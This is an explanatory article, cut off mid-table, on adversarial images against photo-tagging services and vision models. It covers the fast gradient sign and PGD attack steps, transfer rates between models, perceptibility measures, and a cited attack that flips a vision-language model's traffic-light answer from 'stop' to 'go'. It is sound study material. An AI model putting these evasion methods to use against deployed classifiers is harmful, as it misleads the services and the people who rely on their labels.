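# Adversarial images against image-tagging systems, and why they transfer between models

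## What is an image-tagging system, and what is an adversarial image?

An image-tagging system labels a photograph with words for what it shows, such as "dog", "beach" or a friend's name. Photo apps use the tags to make a collection searchable, and Google and Amazon sell tagging as an online service. An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a model mislabel it. For example, *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) altered a photo that Google Cloud Vision, Google's tagging service, had tagged with terms for camera equipment. The paper calls the changes to the pixel values imperceptible, but the service's top tags for the altered version named weapon-related objects.

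### From pixel values to a label

A digital photo is a grid of numbers. Each pixel has three of them, for red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 to 255, so a photo of 224 by 224 pixels (a common input size) amounts to 150,528 numbers. An image classifier is a function that takes in those numbers and puts out a label. Nearly all current ones are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The chain ends in one score for each label the classifier has. A score zₖ can be any number, positive or negative, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

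pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the scores are 3 for "dog", 1 for "cat" and 0 for "car". Softmax converts them to probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the classifier outputs "dog", the most probable label. Every possible photo can be treated as a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. The surface where "dog" and "cat" tie for first place is a decision boundary, which separates photos labeled "dog" from photos labeled "cat".

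The parameters get their values in training. For each training photo, a loss measures how wrong the output is, most often as −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gave the correct label. In the example, the loss is 0.17 if the photo shows a dog and 2.17 if it shows a cat. The training program computes how fast the loss would change with each parameter, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many labelled photos. The list of these rates of change is called a gradient. A gradient can also be computed for the pixels, by holding the parameters fixed and finding how fast the loss changes with each pixel value. In writing on adversarial images, "the gradient" usually means this pixel gradient, which attackers use to change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

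### From one label to several tags

Softmax probabilities add up to one, so a photo of a dog on a beach cannot get 90% for both "dog" and "beach". Tagging has to allow both, so a tagger typically converts each score z separately, with the logistic function 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and keeps every tag whose confidence reaches a threshold. A photo with scores of 3, 1 and 0 for "dog", "cat" and "car" gets confidences of 0.95, 0.73 and 0.50. With a threshold of 0.55, it is tagged "dog" and "cat" but not "car".

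Rekognition, Amazon's tagging service, also uses that figure by default. According to Amazon's documentation, it returns labels with a confidence of at least 55% unless the customer sets another minimum. In one of Amazon's examples, a photo with a lighthouse, the sea and a rock gets all three labels, each with its own confidence. Google Cloud's tagging service gives each label a score from 0 to 1 and a separate value for how central the label is to the picture, according to its documentation, and returns at most ten results by default.

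It is unclear what such a score means. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, observed that Google's scores seemed to be neither probabilities nor the raw scores of a network, and that the number of tags varied from photo to photo. They also had no complete list of the labels. They wanted the service to tag a near copy of a skiing photo as "dog", though it had tagged the original "skiing" and "ski". Their program started from a photo of a dog and changed it step by step until it looked like the skiing photo, keeping "dog" among the top tags. The service tagged the finished image "Dog" at 91%, "Dog Like Mammal" at 87% and "Snow" at 84%, followed by six more tags, and the nine scores added up to 634%. Because a tagger can get some tags wrong and others right, as it did here with "Dog" and "Snow", it is harder to say when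 an attack on a tagger has succeeded than when an attack on a single-label classifier has. The threshold also matters, since a tag at 56% disappears from Amazon's default output if its confidence falls by two points, whatever happens to the other tags.

### Designs in use

The traditional tagger is a classifier with a fixed list of labels. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?* (Xie, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how one is built. People annotate a large set of photos with all the relevant labels, and a classifier learns from the set to predict labels for new photos. MS-COCO, a standard set of this kind, covers 80 categories. The drawback is that people have to start annotating again for each new task, and the work grows with the number of labels.

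Another design matches images to words instead of using a fixed list of tags. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers giving its position in a shared space. Training on a huge number of captioned pictures from the web moves each picture's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other pictures' captions. To tag a photo, the system computes the photo's embedding, compares it with the embeddings of candidate words, and keeps the closest words. Users can add a new tag by typing it in, without retraining the model.

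Multimodal models write their answer as text. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) divides the process into encoding, where a separate encoder for each kind of input produces embeddings, fusion, which combines them, and output, where a decoder generates the answer. In PaliGemma 2, the openly available model used as the example in NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, a vision encoder called SigLIP turns the photo into a series of embeddings in the same format as word embeddings. The program joins these to the user's question, and the language model Gemma 2 then generates a response, which can be any text its vocabulary allows.

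The tags then depend on the prompt. Xie and colleagues tested three prompts on a street scene with Qwen3-VL, an open multimodal model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The open question "What objects are in this image?" produced eleven tags, including "van" and "banner", which were reasonable but not on the researchers' required list. When the prompt included the list, the model added a bus that was not there. Xie and colleagues attribute this error to the model generating tags in sequence, with later words depending on earlier ones, so that where the visual evidence is weak, it can add objects that often occur in text with those it has already named. With a separate yes-or-no question about each object, the model avoided this error but missed a truck. A product can also combine these approaches. Under the prompt in *OTTER* (2025), a large model can give each image up to three tags, and should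 use a preset list where suitable tags exist and otherwise write its own.

On MS-COCO, Qwen3-VL answering yes-or-no questions scored 83.2 on a 100-point measure that rewards finding the true tags and penalises false ones, against 63.3 for CLIP. It also used more than 160 times as much computing time, because it has to run once for every category on each photo. A service that tags billions of photos therefore has a strong reason to keep the faster designs. An attacker usually cannot tell which design a commercial tagger uses.

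Tagging people by name requires another technique, because no training set could include every user's friends. The system finds the face in the photo, and a face encoder turns it into an embedding. The encoder is trained to place embeddings of the same person close together and those of different people far apart. The system then compares the new embedding with stored ones from faces that already have names. If the nearest is within a set distance, the new face gets that name; otherwise it stays unnamed. An attacker can disrupt this by shifting the embedding. The name disappears if the embedding moves far enough from the person's stored ones, and the system assigns a wrong name if it moves close enough to someone else's.

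### The terms for attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. An adversarial image is an adversarial example whose input is an image. The definition does not require the change to be invisible. Researchers usually want it to be, but they seldom test this on viewers. Instead, as Jain and colleagues explain, they commonly cap the size of the change. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the original image x, value by value, to produce the adversarial image x + δ, and must keep the size of δ within a budget ε.

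The size of a change can be measured in different ways. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √(Σ δᵢ²), so it measures the change over the whole image. In the photo of 224 by 224 pixels, raising every value by 12 levels gives an L∞ norm of 12 and an L2 norm of about 4,656. Raising only one value, from 0 to 255, gives 255 on both. An L∞ budget of 12 therefore allows a slight brightening of the whole picture but not a single bright dot, while an L2 budget of 300 does the opposite.

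Neither norm measures what an eye notices, so a change within the stated budget may still be visible. For the skiers image, for example, Ilyas and colleagues allowed an L∞ change of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 of the 255 levels, double the budget in their other tests. They say only that the result looks like the skiers.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters, and can compute the gradient exactly. In NVIDIA's white-box example, researchers ran PaliGemma 2 on their own machine and altered a photo of a red traffic light until the model's answer to "should I stop or go?" changed from "stop" to "go". In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the parameters. The attack on the skiing photo was black-box, since Ilyas and colleagues could only send pictures to Google and read the tags it returned. Some services return a probability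 for every label, Google Cloud Vision returns scores for its top labels only, and Google Photos, at the time of that work, showed labels without scores.

Definitions of "black-box" vary. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, call an attack black-box only if the attacker gets no information from the target system, and call attacks that rely on queries "gray-box". Vassilev and colleagues follow the more common convention of counting attacks with query access as black-box.

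An untargeted attack tries to produce any wrong label by making the loss for the true label as large as possible. The altered camera photo came from an untargeted attack, which was intended to push the top three tags off the list. The weapon tags that replaced them were not chosen in advance. A targeted attack tries to produce one particular wrong label by making the loss for that label as small as possible. Ilyas and colleagues chose "dog" arbitrarily as a target, and it was not among the tags for the original photo. In face recognition, an untargeted attack aims to make a person go unrecognised, and a targeted attack aims to make them pass for somebody else. Vassilev and colleagues cite printed eyeglass frames that can do either.

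Google Cloud Vision has many nearly redundant labels, as *Guessing Smart* (2018) points out, so an untargeted attack that only swaps one label for a close relative has hardly made the tagger fail. The paper adds that a targeted attack need not produce one exact label. If the aim is to pass a dog off as a cat, any breed of cat will do. Papers also define success differently. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* required an attack to remove all of the top three tags, whereas *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) counted any change of the first tag as a success. Their success rates are therefore not comparable, even though both papers tested the same Google service.

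*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) computed perturbations on 20 of the attackers' own models, within an L∞ budget of 12, and used them against Google Cloud Vision. The 20 are source models, or surrogates, and Google's is the victim model, the one the attacker means to fool. An adversarial image transfers when it fools a victim other than its source. For example, someone might compute an image on a downloaded classifier, upload it once to Google and find it mislabelled. The 2022 attack was a hybrid because it also used the victim's replies, averaging about three queries per image. It worked although the attackers knew nothing about the models behind Google's service and little about its label set, which differs from that of their own models.

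### Altering a photo and poisoning a model

All of these attacks leave the victim model unchanged. The attacker alters a photo and submits it to a trained model. Security researchers call this evasion. In a poisoning attack, the attacker acts earlier, by inserting or modifying examples in the training data or tampering with the model directly, and the finished model then misbehaves on unaltered photos. A backdoor attack requires both poisoning the model and altering the photo. In one example from Vassilev and colleagues, the poisoned model works normally unless a picture contains a small square of white pixels, in which case it outputs the label the attacker chose.

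Methods for making adversarial images can also produce poisoned training data, as Zhang and colleagues note. Whether a photo on the open web acts as an adversarial image or as poisoned data may depend only on whether somebody runs it through a finished tagger or uses it to train a new one. Tools that promise to protect faces from recognition may rely on either approach.

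## How can a change too small to see alter a label?

An accurate classifier ought to give two nearly identical photos the same label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that neural networks often fail to do so. They looked for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choice. For an image x, a classifier f and a target label l, they wanted the perturbation r that solves this problem:

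minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here ‖r‖₂ is the L2 norm of the perturbation and m is the number of pixel values. The last condition keeps every value of x + r between 0 (darkest) and 1 (brightest), so the result is still a valid image.

Finding the exact solution is hard for a neural network, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised a sum of two terms instead, with the pixels kept in the same range:

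c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

The first term grows with the size of the perturbation, and the second is large when the network gives the label l a low probability. A large constant c keeps the perturbation small but may leave the label unchanged, while a small c changes the label but may make the perturbation bigger than necessary. Their program therefore searched over values of c, each time solving the problem with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that uses gradients. This finds a small perturbation but not always the smallest, because a network's loss can have many separate low points.

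"Intriguing properties of neural networks" tested such changes on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. In the paper's randomly chosen examples, AlexNet labelled every original correctly and every altered version "ostrich". Across 64 altered images, the average distortion, measured as the root-mean-square change per value on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0065. That is about 1.7 levels on the 0 to 255 scale of an ordinary digital photo. The paper magnifies the changes ten times to make them visible in print.

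Random noise has a much weaker effect than a computed distortion, because the pattern of the change matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten digits. A distortion of about 0.06, computed for a particular network, made it mislabel every digit. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, some 16 times larger, left the digits hardly readable to a person, yet 51% of them still got the right label. With noise of 0.1, one of the networks made no mistakes.

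Szegedy and colleagues had two ideas about the cause. The first was that a small change can grow as it passes through the layers of a network. They calculated an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight main layers could magnify a change. The limits range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. But these are worst cases, and they don't prove that a change to any real image is magnified nearly that much. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* is a set of slides from a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University. It argues that the idea is unpersuasive because such a limit describes the network as a whole, while the puzzle is about what happens close to particular images.

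The second idea was that adversarial images lie in tiny "pockets" of the space of images, too rare to turn up in a test set but so densely scattered that almost every photo has one nearby. Szegedy and colleagues compared them to the rational numbers, which are similarly rare but densely scattered among the real numbers. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the comparison into a toy classifier that labels a number "positive" if it is a positive irrational or a negative rational, and "negative" otherwise. A real number picked at random is practically certain to be irrational, so the classifier passes any random test, even though there are mislabelled numbers arbitrarily close to every number it gets right. Tanay and Griffin point out that this doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule.

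### The linear explanation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler cause. Consider a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x = Σ wᵢxᵢ. If an attacker adds a perturbation η, the score becomes w·x + w·η. Suppose that no value may change by more than ε. The attacker gets the largest shift by raising every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowering every value that has a negative weight by ε:

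η = ε · sign(w)

Every term of w·η is then positive. If there are n values and the average size of a weight is m, the score shifts by εmn. This shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels while the budget ε stays the same, so many tiny changes can add up to a large shift in the score.

A photo of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If every weight has a size of 0.01, changing each value by one level (ε = 1/255) in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the changes have random signs instead, most of them cancel out. The typical shift is then proportional to √n and is only about 0.015, which is 388 times smaller.

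In the earlier example, "dog" scored 3 and "cat" scored 1. Suppose the weights above are for the difference between the two scores. The aligned change can then overturn the lead of 2 by altering about a third of the values by one level each. With random signs, each value would typically have to change by about 131 levels to shift the difference that far, which would ruin the photo.

One level is the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than the precision of its input, but that a linear model adds them all up. They call this "accidental steganography", after steganography, the hiding of a message inside an ordinary picture.

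Designers make deep networks nearly linear because this makes them easier to train. The most common building block, the ReLU, passes on positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Even in networks built from curved functions, designers tune the units to operate mostly where the curve is almost straight. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected an attack designed for a linear model to work on deep networks too.

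### The fast gradient sign method

That attack is the fast gradient sign method. It treats the network's loss J as if it were linear around the original image x with its correct label y:

J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + η · g, where g = ∇ₓJ(x, y)

The gradient g now takes the place of the weights. By the same reasoning as before, the perturbation that raises this approximate loss the most, with no value changing by more than ε, is

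η = ε · sign(g)

If the gradient of the loss for three pixel values is 0.2, −0.5 and 0.01, the attack changes them by +ε, −ε and +ε. The third value changes as much as the second, although the loss is fifty times less sensitive to it, because the limit of ε applies to each value separately and changing one less would not allow a larger change to another. Together, the three changes raise the loss by approximately 0.71ε.

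The best-known demonstration used GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. The attacker runs a photo through the network, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value, keeps only the signs, multiplies them by 0.007 and adds the result to the photo. On GoogLeNet's input scale, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the perturbation as imperceptibly small, yet it changed the label. Computing it takes a single backward pass through the network, while the 2013 method has to solve a series of optimisation problems for each image.

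"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports how often its method works. When each pixel in an MNIST digit could change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rate of a simple linear classifier rose to 99.9%. A deeper network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A limit of 0.25 would be far too large for a photo, but these digits are almost purely black and white, and people can still read them easily. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in ten classes, a limit of 0.1 produced an error rate of 87%.

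### Taking many small steps

A single step uses the gradient at the original image for the whole distance, but in a deep network the gradient changes along the way. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) therefore divides the attack into steps of one level each and computes a new gradient after every step. It uses 10 steps for a budget of 8 levels.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added a random starting point and studied the method under its general name, projected gradient descent, or PGD. It works as follows:

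1. Add a random perturbation within the budget to the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small amount α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. If a value is now more than ε from its original, set it back to the nearest allowed value. Do the same with any value outside the range of a valid image.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

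As a formula, each round computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y))]

where Π, the projection, stands for step 4. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 levels and seven steps of 2 levels. A value that started at 100 and has reached 107 would move to 109 on an upward step, and the projection would set it back to 108. If the gradient for that pixel changes sign later on, the value can come down again, which the fast method does not allow.

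For a targeted attack, step 3 instead moves each value in the direction that lowers the loss for the desired label. Kurakin and colleagues tried this with the label the network gave the lowest probability for each photo, to get more interesting mistakes than mistaking one breed of sled dog for another.

Kurakin and colleagues compared the attacks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photos, using the Inception v3 classifier. The fast method halved the accuracy even at the smallest budget, 2 levels, but raising the budget to as much as 32 levels hardly reduced accuracy further. Accuracy fell again beyond 32 levels, reaching almost zero at 128, where people could no longer recognise the pictures either. The iterated attack did more damage than the fast method at budgets below 48 levels, and the version that aimed at the least likely label made the network mislabel most images even at fairly small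 budgets. They explain that the iterated attacks find finer perturbations, which confuse the classifier without destroying the picture.

Mądry and colleagues saw the same order on a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attacks. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% after the fast method, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The perturbations it found lay far apart, almost at right angles, but produced nearly the same loss, so an image has many perturbations that work about equally well. Mądry and colleagues took this as evidence that no other attack based on gradients would do much better, though they could not rule out rare exceptions.

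PGD is still the usual test of a model's resistance, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it arguably the most widely used attack of its kind. Its many steps help against the source model but can be a drawback against other models. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that attacks with many steps transferred somewhat less well than single-step attacks.

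### How well the linear explanation holds up

Unlike the theory of pockets, the linear explanation accounts for why simple linear classifiers are vulnerable too and why one crude step is often enough. It also explains why random noise is weak, since the noise's effects on the score cancel out on average. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a digit steadily further in the direction given by the fast method, through and beyond the usual budgets. The network's scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong label held over a wide range, whereas pockets would have made it appear and disappear.

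An RBF network is far from linear and responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored example. The fast method still raised its error rate on digits to 55.4%, but its average confidence in the wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the deep network. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and attempts to build deeper ones that resisted attacks failed because those networks did not learn even their training data well.

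Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) provided further support in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*. They used the linear approximation to predict how large a perturbation each MNIST digit would need before its label changed, dividing the gap between the two highest scores by the rate at which the attack closes it. In the worked example above, a gap of 2 that closes by 5.9 per level gives about a third of a level. The predictions were close to the true values for digits that needed only a small perturbation, but became less reliable as the perturbations grew.

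Cubuk and colleagues explain the errors differently. With the fast method and PGD, the number of errors at small budgets grew roughly in proportion to the budget for every model they tried, including linear ones and a network trained on randomly shuffled labels. They argue that neither depth nor the number of pixels can be responsible for this pattern. They attribute the errors to the many images whose top two scores are very close, a gap that training does little to widen. At a budget of 0.2 levels, too small for an ordinary image file to store, ImageNet classifiers lost 10 to 25 percentage points of accuracy. The two accounts may be compatible, since a small gap makes a label easy to change and the sum over many pixels could still determine how fast the gap closes.

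Tanay and Griffin reject the linear explanation more firmly. They first object to the argument about dimensions. Adding pixels increases the shift caused by the perturbation, but it also increases the original score, so the ratio between them stays the same. To test this, they trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s at 28 by 28 pixels and at 200 by 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them mislabel 99% of the digits took perturbations with L2 norms of 4.6 and 31 respectively, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The larger images were therefore no easier to attack, despite having 50 times as many pixels. However, Tanay and Griffin made the larger images by enlarging the small ones and adding some noise, so the extra pixels carried little new detail. Extra pixels in a photo may give a classifier more independent detail to use, and the test does not cover that case.

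They also built a linear problem that has no adversarial images. Every picture had random noise in its left half, while the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the noise. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the right half grey and then the opposite colour, and a person would change their answer too. Linearity alone therefore doesn't make a classifier vulnerable.

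Their third objection is that a theory based on a linear classifier of digits does not obviously explain attacks on GoogLeNet, because the perturbations look different. The perturbation used against the linear classifier is easy to see and resembles an average 3 with an average 7 subtracted from it, while the one used against GoogLeNet is faint and looks like meaningless noise.

Tanay and Griffin propose that the size of the change needed to alter a label depends on the angle of the decision boundary. Real photos occupy only a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. Training determines where the boundary cuts through this sheet, but has much less influence on how it continues outside. If the boundary tilts so far that it runs close to the sheet, a short step off the sheet can cross it. Random noise seldom points in the right direction, which fits the 2013 results. Tanay and Griffin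 proved that a linear classifier's boundary can tilt along directions in which the data hardly vary without losing accuracy. In their experiments, the tilt was reduced by stronger regularisation, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption of linearity. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces joined together, and they wrote a program that finds every piece along a straight line between two images. The line between an image and its adversarial version crossed many pieces, whereas both images would lie on the same piece if the linear explanation were strictly true. For an ordinary digit classifier, the line typically crossed 1.36 times as many pieces as a line of the same length in a random direction. The gradients along the way also differed from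 the one at the original image by more than 250% on average, so the slopes of the pieces were not similar enough for a linear approximation to work well. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces along such lines, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that too much linearity makes networks vulnerable.

The disagreement is partly about the size of the perturbation. Cubuk and colleagues found the linear approximation excellent for the smallest perturbations, and Mądry and colleagues observed that the loss is often close to linear within small budgets. As the budget grew, the perturbations found by PGD became less related to the gradient at the original image, and some pointed partly against it. The linear explanation describes the beginning of an attack well and accounts for the success of the fast method, but it cannot predict which classifiers will be vulnerable.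 *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reported additional evidence for the linear explanation from controlled experiments while acknowledging Tanay and Griffin's objections. Why adversarial images exist is still an open problem, according to *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024).

### What "imperceptible" means

Goodfellow and colleagues considered a change negligible if it was below the precision of the image file. Later work generally allows much larger changes. Kurakin and colleagues limited changes to 16 levels in most of their experiments because people perceive such changes only as slight noise, if they notice them at all. A limit of this kind cannot guarantee that result, since the norms used to measure the size of a change do not measure how noticeable it is to people.

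If every pixel value in a photo of a plain grey wall rises by 8 levels, the wall looks slightly lighter. If a random half of the values rise by 8 and the rest fall by 8, it looks grainy. Both changes have the same L∞ norm and the same L2 norm, because these norms depend only on the size of the change to each value, not on where the changes are or how they relate to their neighbours.

Researchers therefore also use other measures, and the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes several. PSNR compares the strength of the image signal with that of the added noise, so it has the same weakness as the L2 norm. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure, and gives identical images a score of 1. LPIPS passes both images through a neural network and measures how far apart the network's internal representations of them are. According to the survey, LPIPS agrees with human judgement better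 than the older measures do, though not perfectly.

These measures let researchers compare a perturbation with everyday changes to a photo. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average LPIPS of 0.067 for an attack with a budget of 8 levels, compared with 0.006 for saving the same picture again as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for cropping it by two pixels and resizing it. By this measure, the attack changed the images about as much as the crop did, but the perturbation was visible on close inspection in a minority of them, and the paper does not claim that it is invisible. In *RAID* (2025), a collection of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, the distortion grows quickly with the budget. At 8, 16 and 32 levels, the average LPIPS was 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40, while SSIM fell from 0.85 to 0.63 and then 0.47. The paper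 does not describe any of these perturbations as imperceptible.

The measures can also contradict each other. *Anti-I2V* (2026) presents a tool that alters photos to stop people from turning them into fake videos. The tool makes some of its changes in the Lab colour space, where, according to the paper, they are less noticeable to people. Of the six methods compared, the tool had the worst SSIM but the third-best LPIPS. An attacker can also optimise an image to score well on one measure. For these reasons, *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine measures side by side. *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) cautions that a better LPIPS score shows only that the measured distortion is lower, not that people cannot see it.

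*SCOOTER* (2025) compared such scores with the judgements of human viewers, using attacks that have no fixed limit on how much they change each pixel and may, for instance, recolour the image. TOPIQ, a measure that is meant to take the content of the picture into account, agreed best with the viewers. But its correlation with their ratings rarely exceeded 0.3, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and was close to zero for three of the six attacks. TOPIQ gave almost the same score to the attack that viewers found hardest to notice and the one they found easiest.

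In one test in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants saw 25 altered and 25 unaltered images and had to say which were which. They identified 42% of the altered images at a budget of 16 levels and 27.4% at 8 levels. People looking for alterations are probably more attentive than someone scrolling through photos, so these figures may overstate how often people would notice alterations in everyday use.

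A second test in the same paper compared four attacks, all with a budget of 16 levels. Ten participants each saw 40 images and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They were told that half were unaltered, but all 40 were adversarial. They picked 84% of the images from an attack called AnyAttack, 54% from another and only about 30% from each of the remaining two. The test can only rank the attacks against each other, but it shows that perturbations with the same budget can differ greatly in visibility.

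## How often does an image made for one model fool another?

An attacker who cannot compute the victim model's gradient can use a source model to make an image that may transfer to the victim. Published success rates range from a few per cent to more than 98%, depending mostly on how much the attacker changes the image, how the attacker computes the change, and how different the two models are.

### How researchers measure transfer

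A test of transfer usually starts with photos that both models label correctly. The researchers compute an adversarial version of each photo on the source model, within a fixed budget, and run the results through the victim model. For N adversarial images x′ᵢ with true labels yᵢ and a victim model f, the success rate of an untargeted attack is

success rate = (number of images with f(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / N

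A targeted attack counts as a success only if the victim model gives the image the chosen label. Instead of a success rate, some papers report the victim's accuracy on the adversarial images, which is 100% minus the untargeted success rate.

If the second model already mislabels some of the original images, its ordinary mistakes look like transfer. In one test by Szegedy and colleagues on handwritten digits, for example, a simple linear classifier mislabelled 21.1% of the adversarial images they had computed on a small neural network. But it also mislabelled 21.2% of the unaltered digits, so the perturbations apparently did not fool it.

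Lindqvist (2021), in *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples*, required only the source model, not the victim, to label the original image correctly. Lindqvist also left out adversarial images that failed to fool the source. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) count them all in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 adversarial images fool the source, and that the victim mislabels 200 of those 500 and 50 of the other 500. The success rate is 40% by Lindqvist's definition (200 of 500) and 25% by Wang and Ge's (250 of 1,000).

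A mistake with the budget can produce what looks like perfect transfer. The classifier Inception v3 takes pixel values from −1 to 1, so when Lindqvist ran PGD on it with the usual budget of 8, the attack could change any pixel to any value. The resulting images were pure noise, and two other classifiers mislabelled 100% of them. After Lindqvist converted the budget to the −1 to 1 scale, the rates fell to 19% and 14%.

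Any strong disturbance causes some errors, so researchers also need a control, usually random noise at least as strong as the perturbation.

Wang and colleagues point out that several studies test adversarial images whose pixel values are decimal numbers, but an attacker normally has to send an ordinary image file, which stores whole numbers. They recommend saving each image as a PNG or JPEG before testing it.

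### Handwritten digits

The paper that introduced adversarial images also contained the first measurements of transfer. Szegedy and colleagues trained two small networks on MNIST, one with two layers of 100 units and the other with two layers of 200. Both labelled every training digit correctly. For each digit, the researchers looked for the smallest perturbation that fooled one network and then tested the altered digit on the other.

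Images from the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time, and images from the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time. The average distortion was about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise with a strength of 0.1 caused no errors in either network. Noise of 0.3, about five times as strong as the perturbations, caused errors in 5.0% and 4.3% of cases. Random distortion therefore does not explain the transfer, although most of the images did not transfer.

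The two networks had learned from the same digits, so they might have picked up the same quirks of that data. To check this, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits into two halves. They trained two networks with different layer sizes on one half, and a third, with the same layer sizes as one of the first two, on the other. This time they altered test digits, which none of the networks had seen in training.

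When images made to fool one network were shown to a network trained on the other half of the data, the error rate was 5.1% to 8.2%. Noise of the same strength gave 2.2% to 2.6%, hardly more than the error rate of about 2% on unaltered digits. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the same perturbations to a strength of 0.1, the error rate rose to between 22% and 50%, while noise of that strength still gave less than 3%.

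In this experiment, images with the enlarged perturbations transferred much better between networks that shared training data than between networks that shared a design. When two networks had different layer sizes but the same training digits, images made for each one fooled the other 96% and 98% of the time. When two networks had the same layer sizes but different training digits, the rates were 43% and 27%, so transfer did not require shared data.

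### ImageNet photos and several source models

Results on tiny grey digits might not apply to photos. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) repeated the test with 100 ImageNet photos and five networks: VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers. They used only photos that all five labelled correctly. They optimised each perturbation for 100 rounds on one network, then tried the resulting image on the other four.

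They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, on the scale from 0 to 255. Their main results on networks that had not served as sources were as follows:

| Change to the photo | Source models | Average distortion | Result on another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted attack, small | 1 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 84% to 100% still labelled correctly |
| Untargeted attack, large | 1 | 22.5 to 23.8 | 5% to 39% still labelled correctly |
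| Untargeted attack | 4 | 17.2 to 17.8 | 0% to 6% still labelled correctly |
| Random noise | none | 23.6 | 67% to 86% still labelled correctly |
| Targeted attack | 1 | 22.9 to 23.6 | 0% to 4% given the chosen label |
| Targeted attack, larger | 1 | 30.7 to 31.5 | 0% to 5% given the chosen label |
| Targeted attack | 4 | 29.7 to 31.1 | 11% to 46% given the chosen label |

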